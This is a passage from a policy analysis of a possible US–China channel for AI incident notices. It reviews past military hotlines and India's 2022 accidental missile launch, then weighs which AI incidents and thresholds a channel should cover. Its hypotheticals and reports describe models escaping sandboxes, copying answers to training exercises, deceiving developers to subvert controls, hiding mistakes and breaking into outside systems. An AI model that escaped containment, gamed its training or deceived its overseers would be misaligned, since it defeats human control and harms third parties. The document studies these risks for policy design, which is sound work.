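The Defense Telephone Link came a decade later, after years of American requests. Talks gained momentum when President George W. Bush raised the idea directly with President Hu Jintao, according to Patterson's *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*. The two defence departments signed the agreement in Shanghai on 29 February 2008 without disclosing its details. Chinese officials said the link was for "instant contact" on major issues, especially in emergencies (China Daily, *China, US agree on military hotline*,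 2008). Defense Secretary Robert Gates tried the line that April and used part of the call to congratulate his Chinese counterpart on a promotion (U.S. Department of Defense, *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China*, 2008).

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) of January 1998 set up meetings rather than a telephone line. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (1998) provides for annual meetings of two to three days, working groups of specialists, and special meetings on "specific matters of concern". Both sides must agree on every agenda and on whether to hold a special meeting. No article requires either side to report an incident or answer a call. A government that cannot take part only has to say so in writing.

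In 2014 the two defence departments added rules for encounters involving naval vessels and military aircraft, set out in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014). A 2015 supplement added rules for aircraft that meet in flight. The rules do not bind either government. Under the supplement, crews should follow them "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements", a phrase quoted in The Diplomat's *US-China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015), so a pilot whose mission is to drive another aircraft away could claim to be complying.

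| Channel | What it covers | Who speaks | How they make contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential hotline, 1998 | Anything the leaders want to raise | The two presidents | A call, which either can decline |
| Defense Telephone Link, 2008 | Military crises and other defence business | Defence ministers or other senior officials | A written proposal, then a call at an agreed time |
| MMCA, 1998 | Safety of naval and air forces at sea | Delegations led by an admiral or general | Meetings with agreed agendas |
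| Rules of behaviour, 2014 and 2015 | Encounters between naval ships and military aircraft | Crews on the scene | Radio and signals, with a yearly review at the MMCA meetings |

The two departments also signed a memorandum in 2014 on notifying each other of "major military activities". Its original annexes cover policy papers and invitations to watch exercises, not incidents. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities* (2014) makes all of this voluntary. An annex from September 2015 extended the memorandum to crises by setting out how to arrange a call on the Telephone Link.

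### How long a call on the Telephone Link takes to arrange

Under the 2015 annex on the Defense Telephone Link, the side proposing a call should normally give 48 hours' notice, but "during a crisis, a call may be requested without advance notice" (U.S. Department of Defense, *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link*, 2015). *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, claims that the link requires 48 hours' notice and cites this as a reason to build a separate AI channel, but the claim is true only of routine calls.

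The annex still allows for a long wait. The side that receives a proposal for a call should reply in writing within 24 hours, but it may refuse, so a government could take a day to say no and still follow the procedure. If both sides agree to the call, they should try to complete it within 48 hours of the proposal. The proposal must name the caller, the person called, the reason, a preferred time and an alternative, with time zones. If the requested official is unavailable during a crisis, either side may suggest someone else. The Independent reports that the arrangement doesn't prevent top officials from talking immediately, but it doesn't require them to.

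These rules suit a conversation between ministers, who need time to prepare. They would work poorly for the first notice of an escaped AI model, which could spread to more computers while officials were still arranging a time to talk.

### The unanswered calls of 1999 and 2001

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Clinton wanted to tell Jiang that the bombing was a mistake, but Jiang refused the call for several days, according to War on the Rocks. This is consistent with *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which dates a phone conversation between the two men, at Clinton's request, to the night of 14 May, a week after the bombing.

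In 1999 China also suspended high-level military exchanges and the dialogue on human rights, and postponed consultations on arms control, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Karson and Koh propose housing an AI channel in civilian agencies because military channels are more exposed to political shocks, though they concede that no channel would be immune. The 1999 response is a problem for their proposal because civilian talks stopped along with the military ones.

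On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter and an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided over the South China Sea. The fighter crashed, and the EP-3 made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days (Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001)). An American official who advised Secretary of State Colin Powell that night remembered that Washington did not know the condition of the crew and needed "some direct interaction" to find out (ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), part of an oral history of American diplomacy).

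Accounts of the wait differ. Pacific Forum (2022) writes that China answered no calls for 24 hours, and quotes John Keefe, then at the American embassy in Beijing, on "the day of phone calls not returned". War on the Rocks writes that the foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the ambassador, Joseph Prueher. The American Foreign Policy Council also gives 12 hours, but as the time before Prueher could meet ministry officials. *U-S Plane China* (Tate, 2001), a correspondent's report from the White House dated 1 April, already mentions such a meeting. Twelve hours therefore looks more likely for the first contact with the foreign ministry, though calls to the Chinese military may have gone unanswered for longer.

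Karson and Koh claim that calls on the presidential hotline went unanswered in 2001, as in 1999, but Pacific Forum writes that neither side used it after the collision. The unreturned calls that the sources describe seem to have been ordinary calls to the foreign ministry and the armed forces. A better phone line would not have changed the outcome. David Shambaugh, a China specialist, told a reporter just after the collision, "Pretty much all the channels are there to defuse the crisis" (The Christian Science Monitor's *More angst between China, US*).

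Two later cases followed the same pattern. In March 2009 Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea. Kristen Gunness, then an adviser to the head of the US Navy, told the Associated Press that when the Americans called, "No one answered. It just rang." The two militaries spoke roughly 24 hours later, according to The Independent. In 2016 a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone. The ship's crew acknowledged the Americans' radio messages and then ignored them, and neither side seems to have used the Telephone Link.

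### Suspensions from 2022 and the return to regular meetings

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. In response, China cancelled several sets of military talks, including the MMCA meetings and the Defense Policy Coordination Talks. It did not formally suspend the Telephone Link, but Karson and Koh argue that the cancellations made the link unusable in practice. The 2015 annex gives some support to this argument, because it called for officials to review every proposed call at an annual meeting held under the Defense Policy Coordination Talks. Without those talks, US officials lost the meeting where they could have asked why calls went unanswered.

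Six months later, on 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a large Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Within hours, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin requested a call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, who declined, according to the Pentagon's account in Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). China's defence ministry said it refused because the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Austin did try to use the link in this period, although Karson and Koh describe it as lying dormant.

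The two presidents agreed in November 2023 to restore military talks, and an MMCA working group met in Hawaii in April 2024. In November 2025 the American and Chinese defence chiefs agreed to set up military channels to "deconflict and de-escalate" problems, according to the Indo-Pacific Defense Forum's *U.S., China seek direct military communications to 'deconflict and de-escalate'* (2025). Their predecessors had opened a line for much the same purpose more than seventeen years earlier.

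By late 2026 the meetings had become regular. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, lists an MMCA working group in Hawaii in May and a crisis communication working group in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The annual MMCA meeting took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Shenzhen. According to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026), the officers reviewed the past year under the 2014 rules and set the agenda for 2027. The Chinese summary neither counts the incidents nor describes any, so outsiders cannot tell whether the review changed anyone's behaviour. No crisis like those of 2001 or 2023 has yet tested the revived meetings.

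The United States has also used contacts as leverage. It suspended military ties after the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown and resumed them in 1993. After the Hainan collision, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld ruled out ship visits and social contacts, and approved other exchanges case by case (Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts*). The MMCA meeting planned for December 2020 did not take place, and each side blamed the other.

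### Whether scope was to blame

Limits on the channels' scope explain little of this record. The presidential hotline had no subject limits in 1999. The Hainan collision involved the naval and air forces that the MMCA was meant to discuss. The balloon is the most arguable case, because China called it a civilian airship and the Telephone Link is for military crises. But China gave a political reason for declining the call and did not claim that the subject was outside the link's scope.

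Doshi (2020) adds that China rarely uses its crisis lines with India, the Philippines, Japan or Vietnam either. Those lines rest on differently worded agreements, so a drafting fault in the American ones is unlikely to be the cause. Michael Green, who advised two American presidents on Asia, told The Christian Science Monitor (*US-China conundrum*) that China's military has never been interested in such channels because its officers worry about encouraging behaviour they consider provocative. A reliable hotline would make American surveillance flights near China safer, and Beijing would rather the flights stopped.

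There were also gaps in scope. NDTV points out that the 2014 multilateral sea code, on which the US–China rules draw, omits coast guard and other civilian vessels. Pedrozo saw much the same gap in the American–Soviet naval rules. After the March 2009 confrontation, the Federation of American Scientists' *Incidents at Sea* (2009) judged the MMCA inadequate and expressed hope for an agreement like the American–Soviet one of 1972. The National Defense University disagreed, arguing that the rules at sea were adequate and that China sometimes chose not to follow them to make American surveillance more difficult.

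Later events mostly support the university's view. The two countries adopted detailed rules in 2014 and 2015. Yet American officials reported at least nine unsafe or otherwise troubling air incidents over the South China Sea between March and May 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military-to-Military Relations* (2021). Officials from both countries have argued that the rules work. The rules may have prevented accidents between crews who wanted to avoid them, but the published figures are not enough for a comparison with the years before 2014.

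For an AI channel, the more useful lesson is that either government can end a call or meeting by staying away, while a written notice needs only a willing sender and an office that receives it. If Beijing were angry about something else when an American model broke into a Chinese hospital, Washington could still send the network addresses, and the hospital's engineers could still use them. Pacific Forum notes that China has a missile launch notification agreement with Russia, so it accepts written notices in at least one setting.

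A notice would have changed little in 1999, because Washington had already said publicly that the bombing was a mistake. A notice also can't help if the government responsible decides not to send one, so the exact wording of a duty to notify matters.

### India's accidental launch of March 2022

By 2022, India and Pakistan had agreed to warn each other about missile tests and nuclear accidents. On the evening of 9 March that year, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile was a BrahMos, a fast weapon that India arms with conventional explosives. It flew more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan and came down near the town of Mian Channu, damaging property but killing nobody. India later attributed the launch to a technical malfunction during routine maintenance.

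The 2005 agreement, the *Agreement on Pre-Notification of Flight Testing of Ballistic Missiles*, covers missile tests. The 2007 agreement, the *Agreement on Reducing the Risk from Accidents Relating to Nuclear Weapons*, covers accidents. India's Ministry of External Affairs has published both texts. The table compares their main clauses with the launch.

| Clause | What it requires | Why it did not reach the launch |
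|---|---|---|
| 2005, Articles 1 and 2 | At least three days' notice before a five-day window for testing a surface-to-surface ballistic missile | The BrahMos is a cruise missile, and nobody had planned a test |
| 2005, Article 3 | Public warnings to pilots and sailors | India could not issue a warning for a launch it did not expect |
| 2005, Article 4 | Delivery of the notice through foreign ministries and embassies | There was no advance notice to deliver |
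| 2005, Articles 5 and 6 | Launch sites at least 40 km, and planned impact areas at least 75 km, from the border; flight paths that stay 40 km clear of it | These distances apply only to tests of ballistic missiles |
| 2007, Article 1 | National safeguards against nuclear-weapon accidents, as each government "deems necessary" | The safeguards on a conventional missile fall outside it |
| 2007, Article 2 | Immediate notice of an accident "relating to nuclear weapons" that could cause fallout harming both countries, or nuclear war | The accident did not involve a nuclear weapon |
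| 2007, Article 3 | Conduct that the other side is unlikely to misread, and prompt information if the accident may affect it | It applies only to accidents of the type in Article 2 |
| 2007, Article 4 | Use of the hotlines between foreign secretaries and between military operations chiefs, or another agreed link | The duty covers only situations that arise under the agreement |

Negotiators had deliberately left cruise missiles out of the 2005 agreement. Pakistan had tested its first one on 11 August that year, less than eight weeks before the signing. A Pakistani embassy official told Arms Control Today that the agreement's limits reflected reservations on both sides, and that the governments hoped to move towards broader commitments. Article 8 provided for yearly consultations to consider amendments, but more than sixteen years later the agreement still did not cover cruise missiles.

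Extending the 2005 agreement to cruise missiles would not have made it cover the accident, because it applies only to tests that a government "intends to undertake". For the same reason, it would not require notice of an accidental ballistic missile launch, and neither would the American–Soviet launch agreement of 1988.

Article 2 of the 2007 agreement covers accidents, but only those involving nuclear weapons. Its second paragraph mentions accidents that may "have security implication for the other Party", and a missile crossing the border surely has one. But that paragraph narrows the duty in the first paragraph, so it cannot extend that duty to a conventional missile. India knew what the BrahMos carried. Pakistani radar operators could see its speed and course but not its warhead, and that uncertainty created the danger of a mistaken response.

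The 2007 agreement between India and Pakistan uses some wording from the American–Soviet agreement of 1971, but it omits the reference to "unexplained" incidents and the duty to report unidentified objects on warning radars. If Pakistani officers had seen a risk of nuclear war, that duty would have given them a reason to call India while the missile's purpose was unclear.

The 2007 agreement may also have expired before the launch. India and Pakistan extended it in 2017 for five years from 20 February, according to the High Commission of India in Islamabad. *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension in the bilateral Agreement* (2017), from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, also gives 2022 as the end of the term. That extension ended 17 days before the launch, and it is unclear whether the two governments had renewed it by then. Renewal would not have changed the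 result, since the clauses did not cover a conventional missile.

### When each side spoke, and why the crisis passed

Pakistan's military spokesman first made the incident public on 10 March, telling reporters that a high-speed object had entered from India. Pakistan's foreign ministry also summoned India's senior diplomat in Islamabad. India publicly acknowledged the launch on the evening of 11 March, about two days after it happened. Its defence ministry called the accident "deeply regrettable" and announced an inquiry. Pakistan complained that India had not informed it immediately and asked for a joint investigation, which India did not accept. In August India dismissed three air force officers after its inquiry found that they had departed from standard procedures.

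India could have used the hotlines named in the 2007 agreement to contact Pakistan sooner, since no clause prevented officials from using them for a conventional missile. It chose to stay silent, which was easier because the agreement did not cover such missiles. If the agreement had covered any unplanned missile flight towards the border, India would have been breaking it for every hour it waited, and Pakistan could have cited the relevant article in its first call.

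The launch did not lead to fighting, but the agreements did little to prevent it. There was only one missile, and according to Pakistan it was unarmed. It was over Pakistan for only a few minutes and hit nothing important, so the immediate danger had passed by the time senior officials could consider a response. The two armies had also observed a renewed ceasefire along the disputed frontier in Kashmir for a year. India's admission probably helped end the matter, though Pakistan had already held back for two days before it came.

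Most of these circumstances were luck. In February 2019, the Indian and Pakistani air forces bombed targets across the frontier and fought in the air. If the same missile had landed on a barracks that week, a two-day wait for an explanation would have been far more dangerous.

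## Choosing which kinds of AI incident to include

The agreements between India and Pakistan did not cover the BrahMos launch, and an AI channel could have similar gaps if its drafters consider only the cases that made the news in 2026. To look for gaps, they can ask at what stage of a model's life an event happened, what caused it, and whether its effects crossed the border between the two countries.

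### Stage, cause and border

An accident can happen during training, testing or internal use, or after release. In training, a model assigned to repair a program might find an open connection and copy files from a foreign university. The break-in at the American hospital in the earlier example happened during a test. In internal use, an unreleased model managing its developer's software might delete a foreign supplier's records. After release, a customer's agent might flood a foreign stock exchange with faulty orders.

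The stage a model has reached largely determines who knows about it and who can stop it. Before release, the developer usually has the only copy and can switch it off. Once a company has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them.

It is sometimes unclear whether an incident involves an unreleased model or a released one. In October 2026, security researchers reported that a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent was seeking information from a map app. Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) reports that Tencent's AI division attributed the activity to "evaluations of third-party models". By that account, Tencent was testing models that others had made and may already have released. A rule about developers testing their own unreleased models would miss this case, so the text should cover tests regardless of who runs them.

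The cause is harder to establish than the stage. Suppose that commands from a Chinese data centre shut down an American hospital's computers. There are four main possibilities:

- Malfunction: a model under test has left its sandbox.
- Theft: criminals have copied an unreleased model's weights and are running the copy on rented machines.
- Misuse: a gang has used a publicly available model to plan and carry out the attack.
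- A state's act: an intelligence service has ordered the attack.

The hospital's engineers might see the same commands in all four cases, so limiting the channel to some of these causes, or to "accidents", would delay notices.

The definition of an incident also needs to address theft. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) covers harm that AI systems cause but excludes security incidents in which outsiders compromise the systems. That may suit a domestic reporting scheme, but a US–China channel with the same exclusion would miss stolen model weights, which thieves can send anywhere.

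The word "theft" could also bring in a trade dispute. The White House has accused Chinese entities of copying American models on an industrial scale, partly through distillation (training one model on another's answers), according to OECD's *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Theft of U.S. AI Models* (2026). Distillation does not give the copier the original weights, and much of the harm is commercial. Before the September talks, China's state broadcaster asked for a distinction between a "genuine security threat" and "merely technological competition", according to Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Limiting the channel to weights taken by third parties would respect that distinction.

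Military use makes the cause harder to classify, because a machine's error can lead to a deliberate act by a state. A US military analyst reportedly used a chatbot that wrongly identified a Chinese ship as carrying nuclear materials, and American aircraft were on their way to intercept it when someone caught the mistake. This account comes second-hand from HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship*. Biddle (2026) complains in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the technology industry worries about imaginary disasters and neglects this real one. Chinese officials would have seen only a military operation and had no reason to suspect an AI error.

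An incident's effects can reach the other country, stay in the country where the incident began, or stay inside the developer's systems. They can also reach a third country, as when OpenAI's agents entered an Australian government portal. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader test of whether containing an incident requires international coordination. Under that test, a theft of model weights in California could qualify before anyone had used the stolen model abroad.

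### Sudden events and slow ones

Karson and Koh define an AI incident as a "discrete event" in which an AI system's "malfunction, compromise, misuse, or unexpected behavior" endangers life or property. The event must also require "an urgent large-scale response". They exclude slow problems such as gradual degradation. For example, a Chinese program that reads X-rays in American hospitals might miss slightly more tumours each month. Patients would suffer, but an urgent call between governments would do little for them. Officials could deal with the problem at a regular meeting.

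Some harms are continuous from the start. Gomez and colleagues call them "standing conditions" and cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Since these users live in many countries, a rule requiring notice of any cross-border harm would always apply. They suggest treating these harms as banks treat fraud losses, by agreeing on a normal level and raising the alarm only when the rate or severity changes abnormally. The two governments would first have to measure the same things, but even American companies do not yet describe these harms in the same way.

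A series of small, sudden events needs different treatment from a slow decline. A model might make fifty brief intrusions in a month, none of them serious enough for a notice. European rules already require financial firms to group computer incidents that have the same root cause, and Gomez and colleagues built a similar step into their framework. When they tried the framework on ten incidents, a wave of fake images of real people, made without consent, qualified for an international response only because the images were grouped. Each image counted as a minor harm. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, also want definitions to include patterns of incidents. A US–China text could do this in one sentence, by treating repeated events with the same apparent cause as a single incident.

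### Where American and Chinese lists agree

Karson and Koh propose a voluntary channel for shared risks: malfunctions, loss of control, misuse by non-state groups, theft by third parties and unintended effects across borders. They would send "clearly adversarial, state-attributed incidents" elsewhere.

Three American analysts told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, which kinds of incident a channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, named an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expected the two sides to concentrate on grave physical or economic harm, such as an AI system accidentally hacking a hospital and forcing it to close. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks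 using AI.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank, wants an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns and puts loss of control at the centre of the talks. It also wants the two governments to define a "genuine security threat" that would require steps to slow AI development. Using that definition for incident notices would be a mistake, because a government that reported an accident could be admitting that its companies ought to slow down.

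On the Chinese side, Xiao, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, lists five subjects for communication:

- major AI safety incidents;
- unexpected behaviour by frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones;
- significant cyber events that involve AI;
- large-scale AI failures that affect critical infrastructure;
- vulnerabilities in AI systems.

Her colleague Sun Chenghao names loss of control over agents, terrorist misuse and deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings). Cai Cuihong of Fudan University lists cyberattacks, fraud, loss of control, critical infrastructure protection and red lines for AI in nuclear command. Both lists appear in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Jiang Tianjiao, also at Fudan, proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts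 propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

| Kind of incident | American proposals | Chinese proposals | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction or loss of control that affects the other country | Karson and Koh; Triolo; Chan; Sisson; Center for American Progress | Xiao; Sun; Cai | Yes |
| Misuse by criminals or terrorists | Karson and Koh; Sisson, under deliberate attacks | Xiao; Sun; Cai | Yes |
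| Damage to critical infrastructure | Chan; Sisson | Xiao; Cai | Yes |
| Theft of weights by a third party | Karson and Koh | Nobody names it | No |
| Attack by a state | Karson and Koh exclude it; Sisson's "deliberate attacks" could include it | Xiao's "cyber events" could include it | Unclear |
| Accident with military AI | Godek and Elmgren would adapt existing defence channels for physical encounters | Jiang wants a military hotline | Mostly: both would use military channels |
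| Unexpected behaviour that harms nobody outside | Sisson, possibly | Xiao, possibly | Possibly |
| Fraud and deepfakes | Nobody names them | Xiao and Cai on fraud; Xiao and Sun on deepfakes | No |
| Slow harms | Karson and Koh exclude them | Xiao would discuss jobs and child protection in the dialogue | Broadly: neither asks for urgent notices |

The experts' agreement on the first three rows is encouraging, but neither government has adopted their views. Sun and Cai were also mostly naming subjects for cooperation, which is less demanding than a duty to notify. Paul Triolo has proposed a broader crisis mechanism with red lines on matters including model theft and military escalation. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) consider this mechanism too ambitious for now. They would start with technical talks, and perhaps a promise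 to make contact about an "extraordinary or urgent development".

The two sides may also use the same words to mean different things. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes telling Chinese counterparts that loss of control is a shared danger, and Xi has warned of "technological loss of control". But Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, cited by the Center for American Progress, has noted that the phrase has many definitions in China. A Chinese official could take it to mean a technology that disrupts society, while an American engineer could mean a program that ignores a command to stop. The text would therefore need a definition that engineers can apply.

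The American and Chinese sides differ most clearly on theft. A Chinese expert may see little reason to list it while the US government is accusing Chinese companies of it. American officials may also be cautious, because they may suspect the Chinese government. Notifying the other country would make most sense when a criminal group has the model weights and could target both countries.

Excluding state attacks is sensible in principle, since a government that has ordered an attack will not use the channel to explain it. How the exclusion works in practice depends on when it takes effect. Karson and Koh's wording suggests that an incident stays within the channel until someone has clearly attributed it to a state. Jiang's hotline would similarly let a government report that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Such operations are close to the "unexplained"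 incidents in the 1971 nuclear agreement. Drafters should specify in the text when the exclusion takes effect, because otherwise a government could stop answering questions as soon as a foreign politician accused it.

Bessent's wording of 10 November left it unclear which government should report the misuse of a released model. He has since said that "dangerous" Chinese models are already being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If anyone can download a model, its developer may know nothing about an attack that uses it. The government of the country where the attack took place, or where the attackers rented computers, would often have better information. A reporting duty based only on where the model was developed would therefore fall on the wrong government in many cases.

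### Training-run incidents that stay inside the developer's systems

Suppose an American company is training a model to repair software. The model discovers a flaw in its sandbox, reaches another machine in the same data centre and copies the answers to its training exercises. Engineers notice suspiciously high scores, stop the run and fix the flaw. They find no outside connections in their logs. It is not obvious that Washington should tell Beijing about this incident.

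The main reason to include sandbox escapes is that Chinese models may share the fault. A Chinese company might use the same sandbox software, or a training method that rewards the same kind of cheating. Its next model could then escape in the same way, possibly in a data centre connected to the internet. If the company heard about the flaw in time, it could prevent an accident that might otherwise reach American computers.

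Gomez and colleagues offer some support for this argument. Their framework includes near misses that reveal a failure which could affect other systems or countries. These lead to an "alert", in which governments share information or offer help, rather than the more urgent "escalate". In their trial, the near-miss rule covered a case in which a platform for AI agents had exposed a database. The exposure had done little damage but could have done a great deal. They also cite international aviation rules, which require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame.

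However, the framework was not built for contained training accidents, and its designers tested it themselves on ten incidents they chose. They would limit their urgent rules for events without confirmed harm to models already in use, which excludes problems that a developer finds in its own tests. They think such urgency makes sense when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the resulting damage. A training run that engineers have already stopped will rarely meet all three conditions.

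California's law on frontier models, SB 53, comes closer. Most of its reporting duties depend on actual harm, but Gomez and colleagues identify one that applies without it, when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls. In principle, that could happen entirely inside a company. But the law serves domestic oversight, and reporting a weakness to a regulator is very different from revealing it to a rival.

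A developer can also be wrong about whether it has contained an incident. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, notes that some break-ins by AI models in 2026 came to light only months afterwards. If the channel exempted every incident that a company believed it had contained, a government would not have to give notice even when the company was mistaken. The exemption should therefore apply only after the company has checked its logs and found no sign that the model got out. Until then, officials should treat the incident as unexplained.

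The Center for American Progress argues for openness on political grounds. It recommends that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and then take questions. It quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who believes that honestly showing such evidence is "a huge way to influence China". The argument is plausible, but the attack had an outside victim and was already public, so it does not follow that companies should volunteer failures that nobody else has noticed.

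The main objection to a notice is what it would reveal. The victim of an intrusion already has records of it, and the notice adds an explanation, but everything in a notice about a contained incident would be new to the recipient. Beijing would learn that an American model could defeat a particular sandbox, which is some evidence of the model's hacking skill. The description of the cheating might reveal how the company trains its models. If other American companies had not repaired the flaw, the notice could also help a spy break into their systems.

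China would receive this information even though it had suffered no harm and had no suspicious event to misread. Each notice also takes up officials' time. Companies run many experiments, and if every odd result led to a notice, the officials on duty might pay less attention to a message about a hospital.

Each government would also find it hard to tell whether the other was complying. Al-Sayed points out that some hacking incidents became known only because companies reported them, and that light regulation limits what Washington can find out. Triolo told VOA that domestic reporting rules would have to come first. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* finds some overlap between American state laws and Chinese rules on reporting serious incidents, but discusses them as rules for what happens after deployment. The unsigned *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China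 Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* likewise limits its scheme to harm from deployed systems.

American companies might supply most of the information at first. American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed thirty AI companies and found that 60 per cent of the American ones published detailed information on novel risks, while none of the Chinese ones did. Khaleej Times quotes Chan as saying that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". But the review measured what companies publish, and a company that fears bad publicity may be more willing to report in confidence, so the figures do not show that Chinese companies would refuse to take part.

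On balance, requiring the governments to report every contained incident would be too demanding. The sender would reveal sensitive information, and the recipient could neither check it nor tell when a report was missing. The shared-fault argument is still good, but it only requires the governments to tell each other about the fault and how to fix it, not what happened during the training run.

A vulnerability notice could identify the flawed sandbox software, explain how to fix it and leave out the company, the model and the exercise. Xiao's list already includes vulnerabilities. If the software is widely used, the company could alert the maintainers, who would warn users in both countries. Even this kind of notice can become political. Xiao says China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the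 model. A joint format limited to the technical fault and its fix would leave less room for accusations.

Some faults are harder to describe simply. For instance, a training method might lead models to hide mistakes, and researchers might need months to understand why. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, distinguishes continuous sharing of safety knowledge from formal notices to a government in its slides for NIST's workshop *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Godek and Elmgren also separate routine information sharing from incident notices. Contained training-run incidents fit better into the routine exchange, where experts can discuss a type of failure after companies have removed the sensitive details. The channel would then cover these incidents without requiring a notice.

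### Whether a jump in capability is an incident

Sometimes a model turns out to be much more capable than its developer expected, even though nothing has gone wrong. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival of US–China talks to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities. The company said it would not release the model publicly. The model's capabilities worried people in both countries.

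The OECD's AI monitor, which labels news items automatically, separates such worries from incidents. OECD's *US-China Consider Formal AI Talks to Prevent Military and Economic Crises* (2026) classes possible AI-driven escalation as a "hazard", because the harm was credible but had not happened. A jump in hacking skill would also be a hazard. It could fit a loose reading of "training-run incident" too, since nobody intended it and the new skill could harm others. But nearly every more capable model could harm someone, so under this reading each country would have to report the progress of its best research through a channel meant for accidents.

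Governments have a reason to learn about sudden jumps in AI capability in their own countries. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended that the US Commerce Department collect reports on rapid breakthroughs as they happen, because quarterly reports might miss them. The US government could use such a report to protect vulnerable systems before a model's release. But sending the report to China would reveal an American lead, and the US government is unlikely to agree to that while it restricts Anthropic's most capable model to approved American users.

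China would benefit from knowing about a flaw that a new model had found in software used in Chinese hospitals. A vulnerability notice could provide that information without describing the model. A notice about the model itself would be appropriate if the model had used its new skill to defeat the controls around it and the developer could not confirm that it was still contained. The text should therefore refer to unexpected "behaviour", as Xiao's list does, and define this as something a model has done. MacCarthy and Schonander's phrase "extraordinary or urgent development" would suit an informal promise to stay in touch, but in a duty to notify it could cover any breakthrough.

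## Setting the threshold for a notice

Suppose two models escape their sandboxes during testing. One reads a single file on a foreign university's server, and the other shuts down a hospital's computers for a day. Their developers expected neither action, but only the hospital shutdown clearly justifies urgently alerting the other government. The threshold has to separate such cases. Drafters can base it on the harm done, the danger to the other country, or a list of events that always require a notice.

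### Harm already done

*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* sets the lowest thresholds. Governments would voluntarily report any incident that killed or seriously harmed more than one person, cost more than $200,000, or disrupted critical infrastructure for over an hour. They would have 48 hours to describe the model, the failure, its effects and whether it had been contained. The proposal carries little authority because it names no author, institution or date and doesn't explain its figures. It probably predates the current talks, since it refers to the US AI Safety Institute, which has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

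At the other extreme, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI catastrophe as an event that could be expected to cause at least dozens of casualties, counting the injured as well as the dead, or billions of dollars in damage. Six researchers, four of them at Chinese universities, presented the paper at an academic conference in June 2026. It recommends how Chinese developers should prepare for emergencies, and does not propose the definition as a threshold for notifying another country.

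The definition is still useful to a drafter because, as they point out, it is consistent with the top tier of China's plan for natural disasters and with California's law on frontier models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. American and Chinese officials could therefore probably agree to report a catastrophe.

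But a billion dollars is 5,000 times the limit in the unsigned proposal, and many accidents that a government could misread would fall between the two. If a model caused a hospital's emergency department to close for a night without hurting anyone, the closure would easily exceed the lower threshold but fall far below the higher one.

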